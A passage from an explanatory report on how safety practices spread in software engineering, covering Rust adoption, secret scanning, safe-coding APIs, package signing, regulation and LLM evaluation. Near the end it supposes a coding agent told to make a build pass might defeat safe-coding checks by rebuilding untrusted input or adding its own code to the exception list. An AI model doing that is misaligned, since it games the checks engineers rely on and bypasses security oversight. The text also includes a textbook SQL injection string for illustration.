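The borrow checker also rejects some programs that would have worked. One developer told Fulton and colleagues about having to redesign code "that you know is safe, but the compiler doesn't". Static analysis tools raise false alarms too, but a developer can't ignore this one, because the program won't build. The rules also prevent programmers from writing some common data structures themselves, such as lists in which each item points both forwards and backwards, so they have to use a library that breaks the rules internally.

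### The unsafe keyword

Such libraries rely on blocks of code marked "unsafe". These blocks let a programmer do five things that Rust otherwise forbids, including following a raw pointer (a memory address that the borrow checker doesn't track) and calling functions written in another language. The compiler still applies its other checks, which some developers don't realize. *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation* (McCormack, Dougan and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier interview study in which 10 participants thought that an unsafe block turned the safety rules off entirely.

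A company with a large C++ program can keep it and write only new parts in Rust, but the calls between the two languages need unsafe code. Of the 160 developers McCormack and colleagues surveyed, 70% used unsafe code for such calls. They mostly used it when they saw no alternative, and only 26% wrote or edited unsafe code more than once a month.

Within these blocks, preventing harm is again up to the programmer. Many participants had tried Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and detects broken memory rules, but most were reluctant to use it again because it was slow and lacked features they needed. Participants also seldom audited the unsafe code in libraries they relied on. In Fulton and colleagues' survey, only 28% of respondents said their employer had a policy for reviewing unsafe code. Rust does reduce the amount of code to review, since a reviewer can search for "unsafe" instead of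 checking every line.

### What developers gain, and when

In 2020, Fulton and colleagues interviewed 16 mostly senior developers who had introduced Rust at work or tried to, then surveyed 178 members of online Rust forums. About 55% of those surveyed said getting a program to compile took longer in Rust than in the language they knew best. But 89% said they spent less time debugging once it had compiled, and 90% were more confident that their finished code was free of bugs. Only 45% agreed that Rust shortened the total time from starting a project to shipping it.

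Learning Rust takes more effort than using it. Fifty-nine percent of survey respondents found it harder to learn than other languages. A quarter needed between one and six months before they could write a program that compiled without frequently resorting to unsafe blocks, though 27% needed less than a week. One respondent described spending "3–6 months in a cave, breathing, eating and sleeping Rust".

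Google's *Rust fact vs. fiction* (2023) gives a more favorable estimate, based on a survey of its developers. More than 1,000 Google developers had written Rust at work in 2022, and only about 13% of those surveyed had used it before. Over two-thirds felt confident contributing to Rust code within two months, which Google says disproves the rumor that Rust takes more than six months to learn. Productivity took longer, with only a third as productive in Rust as in their other languages within two months and a little over half within four.

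Suppose a developer loses 160 hours of work over the first four months of learning Rust, then saves two hours of debugging a week. The developer would recover the lost time after another 80 weeks. Someone who expects to change teams within a year would lose time by learning Rust, while a company that maintains the software for five years would gain several hundred hours per developer. This calculation leaves out anything the developer can take to the next job. In Fulton and colleagues' survey, 88% said that Rust had improved how they wrote other languages, at least a little, and 22% had learned it partly because it was a marketable skill. Curiosity was a reason for 90%, but it fits into the earlier inequality only as part of the immediate benefit.

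Some benefits arrive sooner. When the compiler rejects a program, it prints an explanation and often a suggested correction. Nearly all forum respondents (97%) said these messages helped them solve problems, and only 9% of Google's respondents were dissatisfied with them. Poor explanations were the most common complaint in the earlier interviews about static analysis, so Rust does well where many preventive tools lose users. More than half of Google's respondents also said Rust code was incredibly easy to review, and 85% were confident their Rust code was correct.

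Employers were harder to persuade. In Fulton and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents had met resistance from colleagues or managers, and 20% had tried to introduce Rust and failed. The most common concern was that people didn't know the language (69%), followed by how hard it is to learn (50%), a reluctance to add any new language (46%) and the difficulty of hiring (42%). The researchers point out that most of the drawbacks for a company come at the start, while the benefits come later and are less certain. Rogers gave much the same reasons why preventive innovations spread slowly. Developers who had succeeded advised starting with a small project that suits Rust or a prototype that the company could abandon, both of which make the language easier to try.

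### Slow builds and missing critics

Later surveys found similar complaints. The Rust Project's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026), based on 7,156 responses, rank slow compilation and high storage use among the main problems, and many respondents worry that the language is becoming too complex. The answers differed little from those in the *2024 State of Rust Survey Results* (2025). Slow builds were also the top complaint at Google in 2022, where only slightly more than 40% found the speed acceptable.

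Developers learn Rust's borrow checker once, but they wait for the compiler many times a day. *What we heard about Rust's challenges* (Huey, 2026) draws on about 70 interviews conducted by Rust's own contributors. Almost everyone complained about compile times, but hardly anyone said that slow compilation currently prevented them from using Rust. Beginners struggled with the borrow checker, while experts had largely stopped mentioning it. Huey withdrew the first version of the article after readers objected to prose that a language model had drafted. The replacement gives Huey's own summary without quotations, so it is weaker evidence than the number of interviews suggests.

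The compiler is getting faster, though less so for everyday work. In November 2026 the Rust Project began running more of the compiler's checks in parallel by default, but only in nightly, the experimental version. With eight threads, checking a single package from scratch took about 44% less time on average. Checking the Rust package manager and everything it depends on took 30.8 seconds instead of 36.7, about 16% less. The average saving was only 3% to 5% for the checks developers wait for most often, those after a small edit, when the compiler can reuse earlier work.

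Experience in other languages can make learning Rust harder. *The many journeys of learning Rust* (LeVasseur, 2026) reports that people struggled more with unlearning old habits than with the syntax, and one researcher at a carmaker found that senior engineers had more trouble than a near-beginner. Some learners hadn't chosen Rust but had been moved to a Rust team by their employer. Companies usually gave new users a course or a book, then low-risk tasks and somewhere to ask questions. For one team, hiring was a reason to adopt Rust. It had searched for two years for a second C++ expert before hiring people who knew no Rust and training them.

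This evidence comes mainly from people who stayed with Rust. *Lessons learned from the Rust Vision Doc process* (Matsakis, 2025) describes how hard it was to find anyone who disliked the language. About 4,200 people answered an earlier survey for the same project, and 18.5% of them, nearly 780 people, rated their comfort with Rust at 1 or 2 out of 5. Only a handful of those 780 left contact details. The interviewers also went to a Python meetup to look for outsiders. LeVasseur heard secondhand about a C programmer who was frustrated that he couldn't simply write to a piece of hardware in Rust, and who gave up.

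Counting the people who gave up on Rust could change the results considerably. Nobody knows what share did, but if a third of those who tried it had given up, and none of them would have agreed that it reduced debugging, Fulton and colleagues' 89% would fall to about 59% of everyone who tried it.

### Android's records

Google has better evidence from Android, its phone operating system, because it recorded what happened to developers' changes instead of asking for their opinions. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares changes in Rust with changes in C and C++ (almost all C++). It includes only changes by Android's own platform developers, most of whom are Google employees and many of whom contribute in both languages. It also compares changes of similar size, using the four size classes in Google's code review system. Rust fits slightly more functionality into the same number of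 lines, which if anything favors C++ in the comparison.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before reviewers accept a change | about 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | about 25% less |
| Rollback rate, medium and large changes | about one-quarter |

A rollback withdraws a change that the team had already accepted. It takes up other people's time as well as the author's, since other teams may have to wait, rebuild their software or investigate what went wrong. The borrow checker could plausibly reduce all three measures because it forces the author to fix many memory faults before review, so reviewers have fewer mistakes to find and miss fewer of them.

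The charts have no units on their vertical axes, so it is unclear how many rollbacks Rust avoids. If developers roll back 4% of C++ changes and 1% of Rust changes, Rust avoids 30 rollbacks in every 1,000 changes. If the rates are 0.4% and 0.1%, it avoids three. The C++ rate is four times the Rust rate in both cases, but only avoiding 30 would be likely to change how a team feels about its work.

Developers or their managers chose which parts to write in Rust, so the languages were not assigned at random. They may have begun with small, self-contained parts that would have been easy to change in any language. Rust code in Android is also newer, while a C++ change often has to fit into code that other people wrote many years ago. Matching changes by size does not correct for either difference, since a 50-line change to tangled old code can be much riskier than 50 lines in a new service. The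 overlap between the Rust and C++ developers helps more, but people who volunteer to learn a difficult language may be more careful than those who don't. Comparing each developer's Rust changes with the same developer's C++ changes would remove much of this doubt.

Google replies mainly by pointing to the trend. If Rust had looked good only because the easy parts moved first, its advantage should have shrunk as harder parts followed. Instead, Rust's rollback rate continued to fall while Android's developers came to add slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. Rust changes have also needed fewer revisions since 2023. Vander Stoep suggests that growing expertise explains why review times improved so much in 2024. The trend is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But as the easier work moves to Rust, the remaining C++ changes may be increasingly awkward, which would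 widen the gap even if Rust itself made no difference.

Some critical code has moved to Rust too. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, the LWN commenter ojeda (2026) gives the example of Binder, the part of the Linux kernel that Android's apps and services use to communicate, and argues that it is as critical as code can be on the systems that use it. Binder now has a Rust version, so Rust is clearly not limited to minor utilities, though one difficult component doesn't show that the average Rust change is as hard as the average C++ change.

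### One near-miss in five million lines

In 2025, memory-safety faults made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Their number had fallen from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). These totals cover code in every language, including Java and Kotlin, so we can't tell from them how much of the decline is due to Rust.

For a more direct comparison, Vander Stoep estimates how many memory-safety vulnerabilities each language has per million lines. Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one such fault. It was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and Google fixed it before release. The estimate is therefore

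1 / 5 = 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines

Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, or 5,000 times as many. Vander Stoep claims only more than a 1,000-fold reduction.

One fault is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such faults are random and independent, a single observation is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 faults in that much code. Even the upper end is only 1.1 per million lines, about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. The more serious problem is that the two figures may not measure the same thing, because people have had many years to find the faults in Android's C and C++ code and much less time to search its Rust code.

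More faults have since appeared. In December 2025, a month after Google published its estimate, OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) recorded memory corruption in the Rust version of Binder. The code contained an unsafe operation and a comment explaining that it was safe because an item would always be in one particular list or in none. But another function temporarily moved items to a different list, so two threads could change the same links at once. The compiler could not check the comment, and reviewers missed the exception.

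Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, wrote that this was the first kernel vulnerability in Rust code to receive a number in the public CVE catalogue (gregkh, 2025). On the same day, 159 vulnerabilities in C code also received numbers. The kernel contains vastly more C than Rust, so these counts are weak evidence of how often faults occur in either language. Kroah-Hartman also said the result was only a crash, although the OSV entry rates the severity as high, at 7.8 out of 10.

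At least three more entries for the Rust version of Binder followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434* describes a flaw that could let a local attacker write to read-only memory and, combined with another vulnerability, gain greater control of the machine. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64467* describes the early release of resources on 32-bit systems, and NIST's *CVE-2026-64466* (2026) describes a listener that the code failed to clear. If all four Binder flaws belong in Google's count, which is doubtful for some of them, and Android still has only 5 million lines of Rust, the density would be 5 / 5, or 1 per million lines, which is 1,000 times lower than for C and C++. If people had so far found only a tenth of the faults in the Rust code, it would still be 100 times lower. We can therefore be fairly confident that the reduction is large, although the exact factor is very uncertain.

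Vander Stoep gives a similar answer to critics who say that unsafe blocks defeat the purpose of Rust. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep does not know why the difference is so large, but suggests that most of Rust's checks still apply inside the blocks, that programmers keep the blocks small and separate, and that reviewers look at them more closely. Companies without a review policy for unsafe code may not get the same result.

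### Security first, speed later

Vander Stoep writes that Google adopted Rust in Android for security, and calls its effect on delivery "the biggest surprise". Developers added very little Rust to Android from 2020 to 2022, and the comparison of reviews and rollbacks begins in 2023. Google had therefore decided to fund the training and accept the early loss of productivity before it had measured the engineering benefit.

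In terms of the earlier inequality, Google bore much more of the loss from an Android vulnerability than any one of its engineers did. The harm it expected to prevent could justify the effort of learning Rust, even without an immediate benefit. An engineer deciding alone in 2020 would have had to rely on enthusiasts' opinions.

Security can also motivate individuals. Three-quarters of the Rust users in the 2024 survey called security a key reason for using the language, according to the Rust Foundation's *2025 in Review*. But people who value safety are more likely to end up using Rust, so this figure doesn't show how much safety matters to programmers in general. Meyerovich and Rabkin surveyed programmers who used many different languages, and safety ranked only tenth among their reasons for choosing one.

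Faster development seems to have mattered more as Rust spread. Google is extending Rust to firmware, the Linux kernel and several of its apps, and now presents the language as both safer and faster to work with. It still emphasizes security when describing these projects, so speed may have made the expansion easier without being the reason for it.

Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, was once skeptical of Rust and preferred C, but by July 2026 Slashdot was describing him as one of Rust's strongest champions in the kernel. The kernel was receiving about 13 CVE entries a day, many of them for small mistakes that Rust's rules can prevent, and he said that the language "makes my life so much easier". A maintainer who has to handle every one of those mistakes saves work by preventing them, so the safer choice is also the more convenient one. It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux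 Kernel CVEs!* (2026) reports his prediction in May that a proposed Rust type for marking untrusted data could eliminate about 80% of the kernel's CVEs. Developers have not finished the type, so the figure is still a forecast.

Even with such support, the kernel's developers depend on other people to make Rust practical. The Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* (2026) lists 13 goals for adapting the language to Linux, up from a single goal two years earlier, and contributors are working on most of them. If that work succeeds, kernel developers who try Rust for the first time will have less to learn and fewer obstacles, whatever their reason for trying it.

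## Defaults, automated prompts and requirements

Companies, platforms and governments can influence what engineers use without waiting for each engineer to see a benefit. Google, for example, decided to put Rust into Android before its engineers could know that the language would save them time. The methods range in strength from advice, which an engineer can ignore, to laws. An employer's expectation, one of the best predictors of tool use in Witschey and colleagues' survey, can reinforce any method between those two.

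| Step | Example | Who does the extra work | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A standards body advises maintainers to sign packages | Anyone who follows the advice | Ignore it |
| Automated suggestion | A bot proposes an upgrade | The engineer who reviews and tests it | Leave it unanswered, or accept it and undo it later |
| Default with opt-out | A code host scans new projects for passwords | The platform's staff, then users who get an alert | Turn it off |
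| Blocking check | The host refuses a change that contains a password | The engineer whose change is refused | Use the bypass, or hide the problem from the check |
| Legal duty | A law requires manufacturers to fix known flaws | The manufacturer, and indirectly its customers | Comply on paper, or stay outside the law's scope |

### Advice and bots

Advice doesn't reduce the work a practice takes. Schorlemmer and colleagues looked at package signing around the dates of several recommendations to adopt it, including one from the US standards agency NIST in 2018 and one in SLSA, an industry framework, in 2021. They saw no effect. A maintainer who read the advice still had to create the keys and look after them.

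A bot can do some of the work as well as recommend it. Most programs depend on outside libraries, and old versions may contain known security holes. Greenkeeper, a bot for JavaScript projects, watched for new versions and opened a pull request that changed the version number. In many projects, automated tests then ran on the updated code. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 2,578 projects that used the bot with 3,619 that displayed a badge showing whether their libraries were current, and 1,273 that used neither.

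Projects with the bot upgraded 1.6 times as often as those with neither tool, and projects with the badge 1.4 times as often. Projects with the bot also went back to an older version 35% more often than those with neither tool, typically after two or three days. Not counting the upgrades that were reversed, they still upgraded 1.5 times as often. But the projects had chosen their own tools, and those with the bot had about twice as many stars on average as those with neither, so their maintainers may have upgraded more often anyway.

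Developers merged only about a third of the bot's pull requests. If each pull request takes 10 minutes to review, developers spend about half an hour for each upgrade they accept. Their caution was reasonable, since 24% of the upgrades that went through automated tests failed them. Library authors also sometimes released several versions within minutes to correct small mistakes, and every project that used the library got a pull request for each version. One developer complained of "too many darn notifications". Frequent notifications don't always make developers abandon bots, though. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* found that 77% of the projects it studied tried more than one bot before settling on one or switching.

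Greenkeeper's users had asked for its suggestions, but *Sorry to Bother You* (Brown and Parnin, 2019) describes a bot that sent unsolicited pull requests to 52 Java projects, proposing that they adopt Error Prone, a free static analysis tool. Each pull request explained the tool and included the necessary changes to the project's build file, so the maintainers only had to click to accept. Within a week, two projects had accepted, 10 had refused and 40 had not replied. One of the two that accepted later removed the tool because it caused problems with the build.

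The most common complaint was broken builds, which happened mainly because Error Prone found errors in the projects' existing code. The bot had automated installation, the easier step, but maintainers would have had to fix these errors themselves before they could do anything else. Google, by contrast, fixes existing faults before it turns on a compiler check. Maintainers also objected that the bot had changed the layout of their files, and one wanted to see what the tool would find in the project's own code instead of a stock example.

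### Secret scanning: a default with a way out

Programs use passwords and access keys, known as secrets, to log in to other services. If a developer leaves one in public code, a stranger may be using the account within seconds. GitHub's push protection checks code for secrets as a developer uploads it, and blocks the upload if it finds one. From August 2023, users could turn this on. In the first eight weeks of 2024, GitHub still detected over a million leaked secrets in public projects, or about 12 a minute, according to its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). GitHub then turned push protection on by default for uploads to public projects.

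GitHub also turned on secret scanning and push protection by default for new public projects owned by individuals, though an administrator can turn them off (GitHub, *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default*, 2024). The change did not affect existing projects or new ones owned by organizations. A new default is easiest to introduce on new projects, where there are no settings or habits to disrupt, but it can then take years to reach older code.

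A year later, GitHub reported that the default had blocked "millions" of secrets and was now blocking several a minute. It also counted more than 39 million secrets leaked across the site in 2024, or about 74 a minute. The default therefore seems to stop only a small share of leaks, but the comparison is rough because the 39 million may include private projects, where the default doesn't apply, and GitHub gives no precise count of blocked secrets.

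GitHub's push protection lets some leaks through to avoid false alarms. It blocks only the kinds of secret it can recognize reliably, according to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023). Keys from newer companies are much more likely to get past it, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells a competing scanner, found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Public commits grew by about 43%, so leaks of these keys rose by roughly a quarter per commit. Engineers who build on AI models therefore use some of the keys that this default is least likely to catch.

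A developer can also override the block by giving a reason, for example that the secret is only for testing or that a repair is urgent. GitHub's pages don't show how many do, but Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022), in *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, studied a similar check at a large American software company. It produced about 142,000 warnings in one year. Developers bypassed the check in 51.4% of cases, removed the suspected secret in 26.2% and abandoned the change in 22.4%.

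Of 113 developers surveyed about a recent bypass, 44% said the tool had flagged something that wasn't a real secret. Another 41 (36%) admitted that the secret was real, and 16 of them had no plans to remove it. Some thought it didn't matter because the secret protected only test data. If these answers are typical, about 19% of all warnings (0.514 × 0.36) were followed by a real secret entering the company's code, at least for a while.

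Bypassing the check was also less work than removing the secret, which had to be deleted from the project's history as well as from the latest version. Developers who removed a secret needed an average of 6.6 attempts before the upload went through, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time bypass. Without a bypass, every false alarm would have stopped somebody's work. The company kept the bypass and ran later scans to catch real secrets. It also required teams to cancel and replace any exposed secret by a set deadline.

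### Making the faulty version hard to write

Scanning finds a mistake after someone has made it. Christoph Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, describes how Google redesigned its programming interfaces so that ordinary code can't contain certain mistakes at all. One of these is SQL injection, an attack on programs that look things up in a database. These two lines, in the language Go, find a customer's orders:

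```
query := "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
rows, err := db.Query(query)
```

The program builds a database command by pasting in whatever the customer typed. If someone types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name, the database looks for orders where the customer is x or where a equals a. The second condition is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. The standard remedy is to put a question mark in the command where the name would go and send the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of the command. Programmers have known this remedy for decades, but they have to remember to use it every time.

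Google's version of the query function accepts only a special type, TrustedSqlString, instead of ordinary text. The functions that create values of this type take only text that a programmer typed into the source code. A customer's name arrives while the program is running, so the compiler rejects code that pastes it into a query. The easiest way to get the code to compile is then to send the name separately, which is also the safe way. A separate check stops programmers from using the old query function, and its error message names the safe one. If a team needs the old function, security experts have to review its code and add it to a list of exceptions.

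Most attempts to spread a safety practice reduce c, the friction of using it in the earlier inequality. Safe coding also adds friction to the unsafe alternative. An engineer who knows nothing about SQL injection, and would gain nothing personally from preventing it, still writes the safe query because the unsafe one takes longer to write.

A small team of security experts handles most of the security work, and thousands of Google developers use its libraries. Kern reports that the hundreds of applications using these interfaces have had no reported SQL injection flaws for more than a decade. Similar measures against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, reduced reports to fewer than one a year in total across hundreds of applications. Kern works on this program, and neither figure includes unreported flaws. Even so, a decade without a report is hard to explain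 by luck. The method suits flaws that an interface can rule out, and the organization must be able to control which interfaces its programmers use.

A programmer could get round this too, by writing a function that takes any text and rebuilds it one character at a time from letters typed in the source code. The compiler would accept the result. Kern says this isn't a significant problem at Google, because such code is so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. The design is meant for people who make honest mistakes.

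### Does a requirement produce empty compliance?

A common objection to requirements is that people will do the minimum needed to satisfy them. Package signing is a good test of this because the four registries that Schorlemmer and colleagues compared treated it so differently. In 2023, Maven Central required signatures, Docker Hub left them optional but had its own signing tool, and Hugging Face had no stated policy. PyPI had discouraged its old type of signature since 2018 and stopped accepting it in May 2023.

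| Registry | Items signed in 2023 | Signatures that were valid | Validly signed items per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% | 708 |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% | 10 |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% | 1 |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.15 |

Signing was more common where it was required, while the signing tool was associated with better signatures. Docker Hub's perfect quality score is partly built in, because its tool blocks uploads with bad signatures. Few people signed, even though the tool made it easier to sign correctly.

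Some maintainers on Maven Central appear to have met the signing rule without giving users signatures they could rely on. Among the files whose keys eventually expired, 16.8% had been signed after the expiry date, so their signatures had never been valid. More than a quarter of Maven Central's 2023 signatures failed verification. A user who checked them would soon learn to treat failures as false alarms, and might then ignore a real attack.

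Voluntary signatures were worse, however, with fewer than half valid on PyPI and fewer than a quarter on Hugging Face. Maven Central had about 70 times as many validly signed items per 1,000 as Docker Hub. On this evidence, Maven Central's requirement produced some empty compliance but far more real protection than any of the voluntary arrangements.

The comparison isn't a randomized experiment, and Java developers may differ from people who publish models. But changes within individual registries support the same conclusion. Signing fell on PyPI after March 2018, when the registry removed the parts of its website that encouraged signatures. Signing rose on Docker Hub from early 2020, a few months after an update that showed users more about where each package came from.

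Getting started also seems to be a large part of the difficulty. On the three registries without a requirement, a package that had been signed once was about 40 times as likely as the average package to be signed again. Some of that gap must exist because some maintainers are more inclined to sign than others, but one-time setup work would have the same effect. A default can remove that work, whereas a requirement makes everyone do it.

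PyPI has since tried the second approach with attestations, the signed records that replaced its old signatures. Each one links a file to the project and the automated process that produced it, and maintainers don't have to keep a signing key. PyPI creates attestations by default for projects that publish from GitHub with its standard tool and trusted publishing, which spares maintainers from managing long-lived passwords (PyPI, 2024). It also rejects any attestation it can't verify, which addresses the quality problem at upload.

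In 2025, 17% of uploads had an attestation (PyPI 2025), compared with the 1.2% of files that had the old kind of signature between 2015 and 2023. Slightly more than 20% of files came through trusted publishing. If nearly all the attestations were on those files, more than four-fifths of them had one. Few maintainers can have decided anything about attestations. They chose a more convenient way to publish, which added the attestations automatically.

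This approach has not reached the other 83% of uploads. Maintainers who publish by hand, or whose old setup works well enough, have little reason to switch, and attackers can single out their packages. When a practice is voluntary, the people who gain least from it are left out, even if their users need it most. A requirement would reach them, but only if PyPI were willing to turn away volunteers who didn't comply.

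### What governments have required

Governments have mostly only given advice, even when they sounded more forceful. After the SolarWinds attack, a US executive order of May 2021 directed federal agencies to improve the security of the software they buy. Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no change in package signing on the public registries afterwards, though they judged this from graphs and did not test the order's effect statistically. This is not surprising, because the order affected companies that sell to the government, and many people who upload packages are volunteers who don't sell software.

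Memory safety received similar attention in February 2024, when the White House published a report urging software makers to move to languages such as Rust. On OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS* (2024), a podcast about open-source security, Kern was surprised that the White House had taken up the subject. The report created no duty to change languages. Two US agencies, CISA and the FBI, later set a date of January 1, 2026 for companies that supply critical infrastructure. Those with existing products in languages such as C and C++ were supposed to publish a plan by then for reducing memory-safety faults, starting with the most exposed parts of their code.

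That guidance was voluntary, so a company that published no plan by the deadline broke no rule. The agencies also didn't ask anyone to rewrite old code, and a company could easily publish a plan without doing much of what it described. The guidance may still have helped engineers who already wanted to use Rust, because they could show their managers an official document, but this effect is hard to separate from that of Google's results.

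The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, does impose legal duties, with fines for manufacturers that break them. It covers most products with digital parts, from smart doorbells to operating systems. Under the timetable lawmakers adopted, manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited flaws in September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers must design secure products and deal with flaws, but the law doesn't prescribe a programming language. They know their products and can decide whether using Rust would meet these duties more cheaply than repairing C++. In the inequality, the law increases s, the manufacturer's share of the loss.

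### When a coding agent makes the choice

All of these measures were designed for a person who decides what to use. An engineer who asks a coding agent for a new feature may not say which library to use or whether to write tests. The agent then decides, and its decision stands unless the engineer notices and objects. An agent's habits are therefore defaults for everyone who uses it.

Agents differ widely in how often they write tests without being asked. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests unprompted for 83.6% of the problems, and GPT-5.2 for 2.4%. At those rates, if 1,000 engineers each gave an agent one such problem and 950 of them didn't mention tests, about 794 of the 950 would get tests from Claude Opus 4.5 and about 23 from GPT-5.2. An engineer who changed models to save money could stop producing tests without deciding to.

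The same is probably true of libraries and languages. Models learn from existing code, which contains far more examples of popular tools than of new ones. A safer library released last month may be missing from that code. Programmers already favor what is familiar, as Meyerovich and Rabkin found, but they differ in what they know. If thousands of programmers use the same model, they may all get the same library, and a flaw in it would affect them all.

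The companies that train the models have the most influence over these habits, and they may have little reason to favor prevention. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, tests often raised an agent's costs without clearly helping it solve more problems. A company that judged its model by cost and problems solved would have a reason to discourage tests. Employers can counter this with standing instructions that an agent reads before every task. One platform engineer can write these for a whole company, which takes much less effort than persuading every developer.

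An agent may not follow instructions, but checks that run on the code apply whoever wrote it. GitHub has begun to offer secret scanning inside coding agents, which lets them find a leaked key before they upload anything, according to *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March* (2026). The same changes let administrators exempt chosen accounts from push protection, including accounts used by automated systems. Code that a company's agents upload through an exempt account will therefore bypass push protection.

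Safe coding should suit agents well. An agent that tries to use the old query function gets an error message naming the safe one, and can correct the code in seconds without bothering the engineer. The friction that Google deliberately added then takes up almost no one's time. But Kern's design relies on developers not to write code that is obviously meant to defeat it. An agent told to make the build pass might rebuild the customer's name letter by letter, or add its own code to the list of exceptions. A company can require a person's approval for changes to the list, but somebody still has to read the code to prevent workarounds like the rebuilt name.

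## Evaluation: from product debugging to routine testing

Engineers who build a product such as a help desk assistant need a quality evaluation to check, for example, whether it quotes the right refund policy. A compiler can reject an unsafe database query every time, but it can't check the assistant's answers, because a correct answer can be worded in hundreds of ways and the assistant may get the same question right one time and wrong the next. The evaluation work starts out much like debugging.

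### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions. For each question, a retrieval step searches the shop's documents for relevant pages. A program then sends a language model the question, the pages and a prompt containing the team's standing instructions. One day the assistant promises a refund on shoes bought 40 days ago, although the shop allows refunds only within 30 days.

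The engineer first collects more failures like this from complaints, logs and colleagues' experiments. This step has an immediate benefit, because the engineer has to find out what went wrong anyway. Each failure then becomes a case, which pairs a question with a description of an acceptable answer:

```
{
    "question": "I bought these shoes 40 days ago. Can I return them?",
    "acceptable": "Says no, because the limit is 30 days",
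}
```

Describing how an assistant should behave can hold up a team for a long time, for example when they must decide whether it should simply refuse or offer to ask a manager. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) quotes a member of a Microsoft product team who found "What is a bug?" the hardest question to answer.

The team also needs a grader to decide whether each answer is acceptable. A program that looks for the words "30 days" is fast and consistent, but it would pass "You have another 30 days to return them". A person would notice the mistake, but might need 200 minutes to read 100 answers. A second language model can grade them much faster, though it also makes mistakes. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 65.6% of respondents agreed that evaluations using language models are unreliable and often need several attempts to show whether a failure is real.

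Next, the team sets a threshold. Engineers used to ordinary tests tend to expect every case to pass, and one Microsoft interviewee had to explain that a benchmark with 63 failures can be fine. But even a threshold that allows some failures can cause false alarms. Suppose the assistant has a 92% chance of answering each of 100 cases correctly, and the team blocks any change that scores below 90%. About 18% of runs would fail even if nobody had changed anything. If a bad change lowered the chance to 87%, it would still pass 23% of the time. Running every case five times would cut the false alarms to about 5%, but would cost five times as much.

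Finally, the team runs the evaluation on every change to the prompt, the documents or the model. Suppose the evaluation took 12 hours to build. Checking all the answers by hand took 200 minutes, and reading only the failures takes 20. The team saves three hours per change and recovers the 12 hours after four changes. An evaluation is especially useful when the team tries a new model, because without one it has to check everything again by hand.

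### Results that nobody can turn into a fix

That calculation assumes the team can do something about a failure. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields from healthcare to law enforcement. Most used models that other companies had trained. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and revealed ten practices:

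| Practice | Interviewees, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Informal first checks, or "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the product's field | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| Turning vague qualities into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing measures for practical reasons | 14 |
| Turning one-off methods into reusable tools | 11 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
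| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |

In a vibe check, someone tries the product and judges by feel whether the answers are good. These checks can be quite systematic. One designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for many characters, judged whether each reply sounded like a real person, and recorded a mark out of ten in a spreadsheet. Automated evaluation was less developed. Only three interviewees used a language model to grade answers, and most of the 11 who had tried to build reusable tools were not yet satisfied with them.

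Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem Van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One interviewee's team measured groundedness, or how well the retrieved documents support an answer. When the interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends". Another tester found a chatbot patronizing, which its developers had not noticed. They accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the prompt, the length of the replies or something else.

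The refund mistake could have at least three causes. Retrieval may have missed the page with the 30-day limit, the prompt may have told the assistant to please the customer, or the model may have misread a page it was given. An engineer can check whether retrieval failed by looking for the right page among those retrieved. If it is there, the engineer can change only the prompt, then try a different model with the original prompt. This takes time, and the assistant's answer may vary from one attempt to the next. In the earlier inequality, a low score that leads to no fix has almost no immediate benefit for the engineer, but the evaluation took just as much work to build.

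Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three strategies, based mainly on what worked for some of the teams. The first is to plan the evaluation along with the product, by asking how each component is likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust. The second is to keep a shared record of what the team observed and changed, and to ask experts to explain why an answer is wrong instead of only marking it wrong. The third is to change one thing at a time. One interviewee's team often threw everything out and started again because it couldn't isolate the problem.

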